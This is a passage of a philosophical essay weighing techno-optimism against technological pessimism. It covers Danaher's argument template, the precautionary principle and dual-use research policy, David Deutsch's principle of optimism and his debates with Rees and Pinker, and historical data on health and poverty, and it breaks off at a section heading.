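# Is all technological progress good? Techno-optimism, technological pessimism and the case against regulation

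## What it would mean for all technological advance to be good

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. Technological pessimism is the view that technology does, or will do, more harm than good, or that nobody can control its harms. The words "optimism" and "pessimism" are older than the debate about technology. According to Mara van der Lugt in *Pessimism*, Jesuit critics coined "optimism" in the early eighteenth century to mock Leibniz's doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds, and then coined "pessimism" for the opposite view.

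Unconditional techno-optimism, the boldest position, holds that every technological advance is good, or that nobody should hold any of them back. Most names for this view come from critics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the idea that technological development is always good and desirable "productivism", and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a creed that sees technology-driven change as inherently progressive. Among supporters, the investor Marc Andreessen comes close in a manifesto that, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), treats science and technology as inherently redemptive. Most optimists hold a milder view. The textbook summary in Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology* describes an optimist who admits that some technologies have done no good but maintains that modern technology as a whole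 has brought enormous benefits.

### Five claims and their opposites

At least five claims pass under the name of "technological progress is good", and each has a pessimist counterpart.

| Optimist claim | Pessimist counterpart |
|---|---|
| Every invention is good. | Every invention is bad. |
| Inventions so far have done more good than harm. | Inventions so far have done more harm than good. |
| We can expect further progress to do more good than harm. | We can expect it to do more harm than good, or harm that nobody can contain. |
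| Removing most evils requires technology. | Most evils have causes that technology cannot reach, or technology itself produces them. |
| Nobody should have the power to stop technological progress. | Somebody must have that power and be ready to use it. |

One harmful invention is enough to refute the claim that every invention is good. Critics of the claim don't have to believe that every invention is bad, and hardly anyone does.

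Inventions can do more good than harm overall without every one of them being good. Suppose that a society makes five inventions and that we can measure all their effects on one scale, which is a large assumption. If the inventions are worth +100, +40, +10, −5 and −60, the total is +85, even though two of them are harmful. A history that covered only the two harmful inventions, or only the three good ones, could be accurate but very misleading.

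We can't infer much from the sum about the next invention. If the sixth resembles the first five, we might expect it to add about 17, their average. But suppose it has a nine in ten chance of adding 50 and a one in ten chance of subtracting 1,000. It will probably help, but its expected value is 45 − 100, or −55, and the bad outcome would wipe out everything gained so far. So someone can believe that invention has been good overall and still oppose the next step.

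Whether removing evils *requires* technology is a separate question, which depends on what people could have done without it. If a change in the law would have brought 90 of the 100 points that the best invention brought, the invention was useful but mostly dispensable. Optimists tend to doubt that such substitutes exist. When a journalist asked Jeff Bezos about climate change in 2019, he answered that "you can invent your way out of any box" (quoted in John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism*). The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general claim, that all evils come from insufficient knowledge.

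The last claim, about the power to stop progress, depends on the skill of whoever would use that power. An authority that blocked only the two harmful inventions would raise the total from 85 to 150, while one that blocked everything would reduce it to zero. Blocking the two harmful inventions gains 65 points, so the authority could mistakenly block good inventions worth up to 65 points without leaving society worse off. If it also blocked the inventions worth +40 and +10, the total would still be 100, but if it blocked the one worth +100 instead, the total would be 50, which is lower than with no authority. Inventions also build on one another, and blocking the worst may remove a component that a later, better one needs. Someone can therefore consistently think that some inventions are terrible and that nobody should have the power to forbid them. This position is much more common, and much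 easier to defend, than the belief that every invention is good.

Pessimists need not be fatalists or cynics. In *What Pessimism Is*, Prescott (2012) defines pessimism as the belief that the bad prevails over the good. Fatalism is the view that the future is fixed and that human action cannot alter it, and cynicism is the view that human beings are essentially corrupt. A technological pessimist can reject both, believing for example that people are decent and laws useful, but that weapons spread faster than laws. Optimists can be fatalists too. Danaher observes that some techno-optimists regard humans as fatally flawed and rely on an unstoppable process of technical improvement to rescue them.

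A pessimist doesn't have to believe in decline either. On Prescott's account, a pessimist can accept that technology keeps advancing and regard the advance itself as ruinous. Van der Lugt rejects the complaint that pessimism amounts to giving up, arguing that it means refusing to take progress for granted, and that people who are sure everything will sort itself out have just as much reason to do nothing.

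### An argument template

Danaher offers the most careful analysis of what a techno-optimist has to prove. It starts from a scheme by the philosopher Margaret Boden, for whom any reasoned optimism needs some facts, some values and a favourable judgement of the facts by those values. Techno-optimism needs a fourth premise, about technology:

1. Facts: the present or future facts are probably such and such.
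2. Values: these are the criteria for deciding whether good prevails over bad.
3. Evaluation: by those criteria, good probably does prevail, or will.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about.

If all four hold, techno-optimism is the correct stance. A pessimist can use the same template with the opposite evaluation. The template helps locate disagreements. Two people may accept the same figures on rising incomes but disagree about whether income matters much (values) or whether machines or trade unions raised it (technology). Danaher's techno-optimism is about technology as a whole, so someone who is hopeful about penicillin but little else is not a techno-optimist.

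The stance comes in degrees, which vary along three dimensions. The forms below are illustrations, and people can mix the entries.

| Form | How far good prevails | How certain this is | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

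The word "prevail" sets a high bar. Danaher considers a looser definition, on which an optimist need only think that technology makes things better, and rejects it because an extra ice cream for everyone each week would not justify optimism about a wretched world. There is something to this objection, but the stricter definition is a poor fit for decisions about whether to encourage or restrain technology. Suppose the five inventions arrive in a world that stands at −200 and lift it to −115. Bad still prevails, so a techno-optimist in Danaher's sense would be wrong about that world, yet anyone given the choice would take the inventions. For such decisions, the change of 85 seems to matter much more than whether the world ends up above zero.

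Danaher considers five objections to the premises. One is that people disagree about what a good life is, which the optimist can answer by showing improvement on many values at once. Another is that people get used to what they gain, so their satisfaction may not rise. Danaher replies that a longer life or a lower risk of fatal illness is still good once people are used to it. A third is that growth may exhaust the resources it depends on, which Danaher leaves largely to the evidence about particular resources.

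The remaining two objections weaken the strong form most. The first is that material technology is not enough by itself, since the same ingenuity that produces medicines produces nuclear bombs. The second is that nobody can forecast technology more than a few years ahead with any confidence, so certainty about a good future looks like faith. Danaher calls this second objection "in a sense, unassailable", but points out that it counts equally against confident pessimism.

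Danaher holds that strong techno-optimism is indefensible, but that a weaker version, dependent on human agency, may be defensible. The weaker version holds that it is at least possible for technology to play a key role in making good prevail, and that whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on our collective choices, including the institutions we build. It also holds that believing we can achieve this makes success more likely, because the belief moves us to act, and that we should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it.

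The third step is the weakest. Danaher supports it with psychological research, including studies of HIV and breast cancer in which patients who believed they could do well tended to have better outcomes. Those beliefs could work through the patient's own stress and habits, but it is much less clear that a hopeful public makes better decisions about a new weapon. Alarm can also motivate people, as Van der Lugt argues about climate change. The second step does not rely on the third, and it bears most directly on policy. If the outcome depends on choices and institutions, then technological advance is good only under some conditions.

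### Whether courts and laboratories count as technology

Because so much of the argument depends on institutions, it matters whether they count as technology. The historian Jon Agar and the critic Evgeny Morozov, whose views Danaher reports, reserve the word for material things and worry that a wider usage would absurdly include institutions opposed to technology. Brian Arthur, who wrote *The Nature of Technology*, starts from material things but also accepts organizational technologies. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the widest definition in *Technology and the Objectivity of Values*, where he treats technology as "humanity at work in the world", including social systems.

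A wide definition of technology makes optimism easier to defend, largely because it credits technology with benefits that a narrow definition attributes to other things. Suppose a court keeps the invention worth −60 off the market, so that the society ends up with 145 instead of 85. On the narrow definition, technology alone would have yielded 85 and the law added 60. On the wide definition, the court is also a technology, so technology gets credit for all 145. This mostly removes the objection that technology is insufficient by itself, because whatever else was needed now counts as technology. But it also leaves optimists claiming little more than that improving human life takes human effort and organization.

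The wide definition also creates problems for the optimist. It includes secret police and slave markets, which are ways of organizing people for a purpose, so the claim that every invention is good becomes even harder to defend. It would also make a well-designed ban an advance in technology. Danaher suggests treating material and institutional technologies as two kinds with a blurred boundary, and argues that a good future needs both. A society needs some way of turning ideas, such as Leonardo's sketches of a helicopter, into working objects, and some way of choosing among those ideas. The existing ways are imperfect, because markets select what is profitable and democracies select what the majority prefers, and neither selects specifically for what does good.

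### Neutral tools

One reply to any list of harmful inventions is the neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of tools are good or bad, not the tools themselves. In Miller's example from *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, someone can use a knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* notes that techno-optimists commonly take this line. But if no tool is good or bad, then it is false that every invention is good, and an unconditional optimist has to argue instead that people will use inventions well.

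Pitt is the thesis's main philosophical defender, in a paper titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". As Heyndels (2023) explains in *Technology and Neutrality*, Pitt argues that if artefacts embodied moral values, we could identify those values empirically, and since we cannot, artefacts do not embody them. Looking at a road bridge, Pitt sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

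Miller answers that an artefact embodies a value when it has a value-laden function, that function requires certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably explains those features. An ordinary example is the high bars that divide some city benches into single seats and so stop homeless people from sleeping on them. An extreme one is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers for speed and did not keep people's ashes separate. Heyndels finds Miller's case against Pitt unconvincing but reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Pitt wrongly assumes an artefact is only a physical object. Artefacts also have functions, which historians and sociologists establish by ordinary research. Once we know what a gas chamber was for, and that people used it for that, we have identified the value it embodies.

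This seems right, but it shows only that some artefacts carry values. Others may be neutral, perhaps including the knife. The argument also changes little in the accounts of the five inventions, because a neutral device still makes the world worse if people will foreseeably use it for murder. Whether technology is neutral matters more for questions of responsibility. Miller cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' blind devotion to their tasks and wrote that the seeming neutrality of technology left them without scruples.

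### Dual use and precaution

Knowledge or tools are dual use when they serve both helpful and harmful ends. Dynamite is the classic example. People have used it to kill, although Heyndels notes that, by most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend this. Calling something dual use doesn't settle how its benefits and harms compare, or whether the thing itself is neutral. But it does imply that blocking only the harm is harder than the example of the five inventions suggested. The invention worth +10 might combine +70 from its use in hospitals with −60 from its use in war. A ban would remove both, so keeping the +70 while preventing the −60 requires controlling who uses the invention, or how.

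Research on dangerous germs is the standard modern counterexample to the claim that all technological advance is good. The United States has had federal rules on "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences since 2012. The stricter *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of July 2026 declares that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should undertake such research anywhere, in any circumstance. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it to spread or to defeat a vaccine, and that could have significant consequences for society. The government has thus formally rejected the idea that every advance is worth having, even though it describes life-sciences research as necessary.

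Infectious-disease experts objected that limits on carefully regulated work could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The policy does allow the development of medical countermeasures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether officials can distinguish experiments that lead to protection from those that mainly create a hazard.

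When it is unclear whether work is of the dangerous kind, the U.S. Government requires an independent review to establish that it is not before an agency may fund it. This is close to the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities should restrict an innovation until someone shows it to be safe enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two official wordings that differ in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Opponents of the principle are usually objecting to a version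 like Wingspread's.

Some philosophers turn the principle into a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between one option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. But if the favourable circumstances have a probability of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would therefore apply maximin only when we cannot estimate the probabilities, we care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. A new kind of bicycle would not meet these conditions, but an enhanced virus might. Without limits like these, the principle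 is open to the charge of paralysis. Withholding a new vaccine until someone proves it safe also puts people in danger, so a rule against every uncertain threat would forbid both releasing the vaccine and withholding it.

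## Deutsch's argument that evils come from lack of knowledge

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, has a deeper objection to the precautionary principle than that it causes paralysis. He thinks that most of the dangers ahead are unforeseen, and that the main protection against them is knowledge nobody has yet. This view rests on what he calls the principle of optimism, which holds that insufficient knowledge causes all evils.

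In *The Principle of Optimism*, part of chapter 9 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch offers the thesis mainly as an explanation of failure. He says that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". The principle leaves open whether good prevails, so it is neither a forecast of success nor techno-optimism in Danaher's sense. Someone could accept it and still expect civilization to collapse next year, believing that nobody will discover in time how to prevent it.

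### From the laws of physics to optimism

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. If the laws of nature do not forbid something, people can achieve it once they know how.
2. The laws of nature do not make any evil permanent.
3. So when an evil persists, people lack the knowledge to remove it.
4. Knowledge grows through guessing and criticism, and nothing sets a limit to its growth.
5. Nobody can predict new knowledge, so nobody can foresee most future dangers or their remedies.
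6. The best protection is therefore to create knowledge quickly, and to keep the institutions that find and correct mistakes.

Deutsch calls the first step the "momentous dichotomy". *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), the transcript of a conversation between Deutsch and the writer Sam Harris, contains a short proof of it. Suppose some physical change were impossible even for people with complete knowledge. That impossibility would itself be a regularity in nature, and the laws of nature would explain it. So people with complete knowledge could make any change that those laws permit.

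Harris suspected a trick of words and offered a counterexample. Two surgeons are on an island when a friend develops appendicitis. They know how to operate, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese, so they cannot make a scalpel. Deutsch replied that physical laws also cause gaps like this. The speed of light prevents anyone on Earth from reaching the nearest star within a year, though not from reaching it eventually. Likewise, perhaps no knowledge could turn the materials on the island into surgical instruments before the patient dies.

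The reply saves the dichotomy only by making what physics permits depend on where people are, what they have and how much time is left. Physics then forbids rescuing the patient on the island, and it doesn't help the patient that physics permits appendectomies in general. Deutsch allows for this in his book, where he says that, for any evil, either the laws of physics forbid removing it in a given time with the available resources, or there is a way to do so. He calls the evils that cannot be overcome in the short run "parochial", but most of the evils that people suffer are of this kind.

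The claim is very ambitious on longer timescales. Deutsch imagines a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system, containing almost nothing but stray hydrogen atoms. A suitably programmed machine could collect the hydrogen, convert it into heavier elements, and build a space station and eventually a colony. The Earth is less different from that cube than it looks, since people need technology to survive here too. Deutsch told Harris that without it he would die within hours in Oxford in December.

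The second step is an assumption, as Deutsch acknowledges. Physics rules out some things, such as reliable prophecy, but he assumes that none of these prohibitions has to be an evil. Disease is his main example of an evil that physics allows us to eliminate. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. He says the same of ageing. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up the patient's personality. This exception matters more than its brief mention suggests, because it shows that some losses are final, even if later knowledge may prevent similar ones.

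Deutsch relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows. On this view, people form theories by guessing at explanations to solve problems, not by deriving them from observations. They then criticize and test the guesses and keep those that survive. This error correction needs a culture that tolerates critics, which Deutsch thinks nearly every society before the European Enlightenment lacked. He uses the term "static societies" for those that suppress new ideas and so hardly change.

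Nobody can know the outcome of this process in advance, since anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. Deutsch gave the example of electricity in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Walker. If someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge would be needed to generate all the electricity people wanted in 2000, nobody would have pointed to the properties of the uranium atom.

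Deutsch also thinks that ignorance of future discoveries makes forecasts too gloomy. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his lectures, reports his view that serious attempts to predict the future from existing knowledge lean towards bad outcomes. In his book, he finds this error in arguments about overpopulation. We can easily calculate what each additional person would consume, but we cannot know what that person would discover.

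This argument has some merit, but the uranium example also supports the opposite conclusion. A forecaster in 1900 who missed nuclear power would have missed the atomic bomb as well. Present forecasts leave out both undiscovered remedies and undiscovered weapons, so we can't infer from the unpredictability of knowledge alone whether they are too pessimistic or too optimistic overall.

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic critique, notes that Deutsch seems to insist on unpredictability most strongly when the prediction is pessimistic. Yet he predicts in his own book that medicine will cure illness and old age within the next few lifetimes.

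### Why Deutsch rejects precaution

In *The Beginning of Infinity* and the essay *Optimism, Pessimism and Cynicism*, Deutsch uses the Black Death, Roman lead and the extinct human species as examples of the harm ignorance causes. Europeans in the 1340s did not know that a bacterium caused the plague. Caution about new inventions would not have helped them, since no invention was to blame. They needed antibiotics, which were not developed for another six centuries. Romans ran their water through lead pipes with little understanding of how lead poisons people. Neanderthals had fire and stone tools, but not whatever further knowledge would have kept them alive.

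Precaution keeps people away from dangers they have already thought of. New knowledge can help even with dangers that nobody was studying, partly because it increases wealth, which Deutsch defines as the range of physical transformations that someone can bring about. A wealthier society in this sense has more ways to respond to unexpected dangers.

He still warns against ignoring risks, and calls it reckless to proceed as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen, which he defines as blind optimism. Blind pessimism, which he equates with the precautionary principle, is avoiding everything not known to be safe. Both mistakes involve an assumption about safety, since a blind optimist assumes that the new thing is safe and a blind pessimist assumes that it is safe to go without it.

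Deutsch also argues that the precautionary principle, applied consistently, supports innovation. He considers past civilizations' caution about innovation perverse, because they were so poor and understood so little. Pessimists reply that our civilization is an exception. Deutsch answers that we can't be sure our knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that our wealth is sufficient for problems we have not foreseen. So a consistently cautious person should adopt the policy that would always have been beneficial in the past, which is innovation and, in emergencies, even blind optimism about the benefits of new knowledge.

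This argument is ingenious, but it applies only to a strict version of the precautionary principle. A rule to avoid everything we do not know to be safe is at least as demanding as the Wingspread statement. It is far more demanding than the Rio Declaration, or than Gardiner's proposal to reserve maximin for cases where a realistic option could have an unacceptable outcome. Someone could agree with Deutsch about unforeseen dangers and still want to restrict a particular kind of experiment whose danger is well understood.

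The argument also assumes that more innovation would have helped every civilization that fell. This is very hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with more innovation. And for any collapse, a historian can think of some piece of knowledge that would have prevented it, so no collapse could count against the claim. Deutsch might reply that his principle belongs to philosophy rather than science, and that we should judge a philosophical theory by how well it explains things and survives criticism. That is a fair defence of the principle, but there is still little historical evidence for the claim about civilizations.

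Some of his examples support his argument better than others. The Black Death fits it well. But lead plumbing was itself a technology, and a Roman who distrusted it and kept to clay pipes would have been better off. The Romans also had some knowledge of the danger. The architect Vitruvius recommended clay pipes in the first century BC because he thought lead was harmful, but builders kept using lead. Nobody knows for certain why the Neanderthals died out, but if competition with our own species contributed, then one group's knowledge helped destroy another.

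Those societies, unlike ours, also had no technology that could end the human species, though a Roman engineer could poison a city. So even if innovation always helped in the past, that record comes from a time when humanity could survive any mistake an inventor made.

Deutsch's conclusion that faster progress protects people holds if protective knowledge, including political knowledge, speeds up along with everything else. Suppose a society makes one discovery a year. The 60th is a terrible weapon and the 100th is a defence against it, so the society is exposed for 40 years. If it doubles its pace in every field, it gets the weapon in year 30 and the defence in year 50, and the exposure falls to 20 years. But suppose the defence is a system of inspections that rival states have to learn to trust, which takes until year 100 however fast the laboratories work. Doubling the pace of invention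 then brings the weapon forward to year 30 and lengthens the exposure to 70 years.

Deutsch's story of the condemned prisoner raises a similar difficulty. A king sentences a man to death, and the man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the king or the horse might die, or the prisoner might think of an escape he can't yet imagine. Deutsch admires the prisoner for refusing to plan as if no new idea will come. The prisoner is right to gamble, but he has nothing to lose. It is less obviously wise for a society that is doing tolerably well and could lose everything to gamble on ideas it does not yet have.

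### Malice as missing moral knowledge

Some evils seem to come from people who know exactly what they are doing. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* mentions a con artist who seduces a widow to steal her savings. It also raises the possibility of the Islamic State learning to make nuclear weapons, in which case the problem would appear to be too much knowledge.

Deutsch answers that such people lack moral knowledge. He regards morality as a set of theories that grows by error correction, much as science does. People begin with inborn desires and aversions and soon start to revise them. His favourite example is parachuting, which turns an inborn fear of heights into a source of fun. Societies revise their morals too, and Deutsch counts the view that slavery is an abomination as a discovery. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an email interview with Horgan, he argues that a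 permanent peace is possible because war is an evil, all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and nothing except the laws of physics can prevent people from creating knowledge.

This commits Deutsch to the controversial view that there is objective progress in morality. He writes that the principle of optimism would be false if any field, such as morality, had no objective progress, so anyone who thinks moral disagreements have no right answers must reject the principle. Sceptics about morality object that nobody can derive moral claims from observation. Deutsch replies that nobody can derive scientific theories from observation either, and that in both fields people guess and then criticize their guesses.

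Even if Deutsch is right that moral knowledge exists, people can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. This is an old objection to the view, associated with Socrates, that nobody does wrong knowingly. Fanatics also don't want to be corrected. Someone dying of plague would gladly have taken an antibiotic, but someone who believes in a holy war regards the arguments against it as temptations.

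Deutsch could say that in these cases we are the ones who lack knowledge, because we do not know how to persuade such people or stop them. He said something close to this in 2023, when he told Pinker that we have not worked out how to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors and that we will have to eventually, "otherwise we're doomed". The reply works, but it weakens the thesis. If any evil counts as ignorance whenever someone does not know how to prevent it, the thesis is close to a tautology. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this worry and answers that the thesis's real content is its denial of barriers, which seems right. Knowing that no law of nature makes war or ageing inevitable is useful, particularly for people inclined to fatalism, but the principle is very little help in judging whether a particular invention will make things better.

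Deutsch's argument also tends to obscure an asymmetry between technical and moral knowledge. Anyone who can follow a recipe for a weapon can use it, but moral knowledge protects the rest of us only if nearly everyone accepts it. Deutsch told Pinker that our culture is remarkably good at achieving this, and that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. At that rate, a world of eight billion people would have about 80 dangerous people, and whether that is reassuring depends almost entirely on what they can get hold of.

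### Martin Rees and the gap between technology and politics

Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal and former president of the Royal Society, worries about this. He and Deutsch debated in London in October 2015, at an event that the Royal Society of Arts held with the British Museum and King's College London. The event page, RSA's *Optimism, Knowledge and the Future of Enlightenment*, contrasted the Enlightenment's confidence in knowledge with a new emphasis on its dangers, and raised the question of whether people now needed that confidence above all. In the debate, Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge (*Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, 2015). Rees argued as a technological optimist and political pessimist, and warned of potentially catastrophic risks.

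Rees has explained that position in many interviews: he is optimistic about technology but pessimistic about what people do with it. He told the Future of Life Institute that seven and a half billion people could not be living such good lives without technology. In Planetary Ecology's *On the future* (2019), he says that we already know enough to provide a good life for everyone, and that our failure to do so is political and ethical. In Philps's *Astrophysicist Martin Rees* (2019), he describes a gap between the wonderful uses people could make of new technologies and what is actually happening.

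He also thinks that this century is more dangerous than earlier ones. In Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, recorded during the COVID-19 pandemic, he says this is because the population is larger than ever and the world is so interconnected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere. He adds that technology now lets a few people cause massive disruption through cyber or biological attacks.

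According to Edge's *What are you optimistic about?*, Rees guessed in his book *Our Final Century* that civilization had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a disastrous setback, and many of his colleagues expected worse and considered him an optimist. In Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, he puts the risk of a very severe setback at 50 per cent or more but admits that nobody can really calculate it. Deutsch rejects such probabilities altogether.

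Deutsch and Rees both credit technology with enormous benefits, and neither believes that physics prevents a much better world. They disagree about whether political failure is a lack of knowledge in the way that not yet having a vaccine is. Rees thinks world poverty persists even though people know how to end it. Deutsch has to say that some knowledge is still missing, such as how to build institutions that would use what people already know.

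Deutsch has some evidence that political knowledge does grow. He told Pinker that people once had what sounded like conclusive arguments against democracy, such as that 51 per cent of voters would tax the other 49 per cent into starvation, and that this did not happen. So it would be wrong to treat politics as permanently hopeless, but Rees's argument requires only that politics improve more slowly than the power of small groups grows, as happens in the example of the weapon and the inspections. Rees seems to have the stronger argument about the next few decades, even if Deutsch is right about the next few centuries.

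### What Deutsch concedes

Deutsch acknowledges more danger than his reputation suggests. He told Harris that because the future is unpredictable, nothing guarantees that our civilization or even our species will survive, though he does think it is guaranteed that we *can* survive. He considered it plausible that people will stabilize civilization indefinitely and also plausible that they won't. He called fear of failure very rational, since without it people would not work hard enough to prevent failure. In the interview with Horgan, he said his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, together with the lack of any plan to defend against them.

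While discussing artificial intelligence (AI) with Harris, Deutsch made the concession that most weakens the case for speed. He said that how to manage the world as knowledge grows is a real problem, because in some ways people need only misuse knowledge once "to end the whole project of humanity". In *David Deutsch*, an interview for *The Spectator* (Colwell, 2025), he said that rational processes test more ideas and therefore make more mistakes, and larger ones, and that good cultures correct them. That is a sensible attitude to failed policies and bad theories, but not to a mistake that would leave nobody to correct it. Deutsch's own premises therefore seem to call for some precaution with technologies that could cause such a mistake.

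Deutsch came close to accepting this in 2023. Walker asked him and Pinker whether it would be reasonable to halt or slow the development of any technology, and Pinker suggested gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Deutsch first distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, as the Americans did with the Manhattan Project. He agreed that there could be cases for halting research altogether but could not think of one. He then allowed that there might, in some circumstances, be an argument for a moratorium on gain-of-function work. He worried that not everybody would obey, and that bad actors certainly would not if the research promised them a military advantage.

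That worry shows that a moratorium would not be enough by itself, but it is a weaker reason for not having one. Stopping work in law-abiding laboratories still prevents their accidents and denies bad actors the methods those laboratories would have published. A moratorium would be a mistake if it mainly stopped work on defences, which is presumably why the American policy of July 2026 leaves room for medical countermeasures. Pinker added that some weapons exist only because a government decides to spend a fortune on them. Deutsch accepted that holding back could delay such a weapon, but thought the delay would be finite because the cost of making one falls as knowledge grows. A finite delay could still be valuable if people used it to prepare.

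### Artificial general intelligence

In the same dialogue, Deutsch said he saw no sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and guessed that people would be talking only about ordinary AI "for a very long time yet". He compared AGI safety research to starship safety research, since nobody knew what technology either would use. AI has advanced quickly since then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 to expect rapid and significant change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes AI over the past year as "beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously".

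Whether this counts against Deutsch depends partly on what he means by AGI, which is a program that can create new explanations as people do. He concludes that such a program would be a person with rights. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes an earlier talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Deutsch repeated the point to Colwell in December 2025, saying that the field was nowhere near AGI and that large language models were not the way to get there.

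He has, however, said what would change his mind. At a public conversation on 24 September 2025, reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters most to him because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. By that standard, an AI system that solves hard scientific problems set by people is not yet a general intelligence, though one that works autonomously at the frontier comes closer than anything that existed in 2023.

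The comparison with starships has aged worse. There are still no starships, but there are AI systems that do original research. Engineers can study how those systems fail or how people might misuse them without first settling whether they are persons. Deutsch's guess of "a very long time" also conflicted with his own theory. He believes that AGI requires a breakthrough in understanding how minds create explanations, and that nobody can predict breakthroughs. If so, he had no more basis for expecting a long wait than others had for expecting a short one.

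## The argument from the historical record

Most techno-optimists rely on history more than on a theory of knowledge. For over two centuries, new technology has accompanied enormous improvements in human life, and they infer that it probably will in future. Deutsch can't use this argument, because he follows Popper in denying that past cases can support a prediction in this way. But the argument's premises are much easier to check than his principle of optimism.

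The best-known advocates of this argument are Steven Pinker, the science writer Matt Ridley and the economist Julian Simon. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Danaher treats as the model of the genre, Pinker argues that life has improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years by many measures, including poverty, infectious disease, equal rights and democratic government. Ridley gives much of the credit to markets, which reward useful ideas and weed out others.

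Simon added an explanation of why the trend should continue. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that growth depends on ideas, which have no obvious limit. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to find more of it or invent a substitute. This explanation makes the argument much stronger, because a trend alone could stop at any time. If Simon was right about why past shortages ended, there is some reason to expect people to overcome the next one.

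### The figures, and technology's share of them

| Measure | Early 1800s | 1990 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% | About 9% | Just under 4% |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 years | About 64 years | About 73 years |
| People in extreme poverty | Roughly 75–85% | About 43% | About 10% |

The recent figures are United Nations and World Bank estimates. The oldest are historians' reconstructions, which are much rougher, especially for poverty. The World Bank now counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to a little over 800 million, while the world's population grew by nearly 3 billion.

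It is much harder to say how much of this improvement was due to technology, and researchers have no agreed breakdown. The evidence is clearest for vaccines. In 2024, a study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since 1974 and accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality worldwide.

The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gains in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to things that helped people at any given income, such as vaccines, insecticides and better public health services, but his method could not separate the effects of the inventions from those of the better services.

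Estimates for particular measures can also change greatly. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later studied more cities and found that neither filtering nor chlorinating the water had contributed substantially to the fall.

There is a stronger case for crediting institutions and trade with the fall in poverty. According to the World Bank, China accounts for almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction in the four decades after 1980. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated that about half of the growth in China's crop output between 1978 and 1984 came from the shift from collective to household farming. Exports became important later. But farmers also needed fertilizer and improved seeds, and the exporting factories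 used machines already invented elsewhere.

Technology's share of these gains also has no single correct value, because it depends on what was already in place. Suppose a vaccine alone would save 10 lives because few people could get it, clinics alone would save 20, and the two together save 100. The vaccine adds 80 lives if the clinics came first, but only 10 if it came first. So the record supports the claim that technology was necessary for most of these gains. It doesn't show that technology would have produced them regardless of the institutions in place, and Pinker and Ridley don't claim that it would.

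### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

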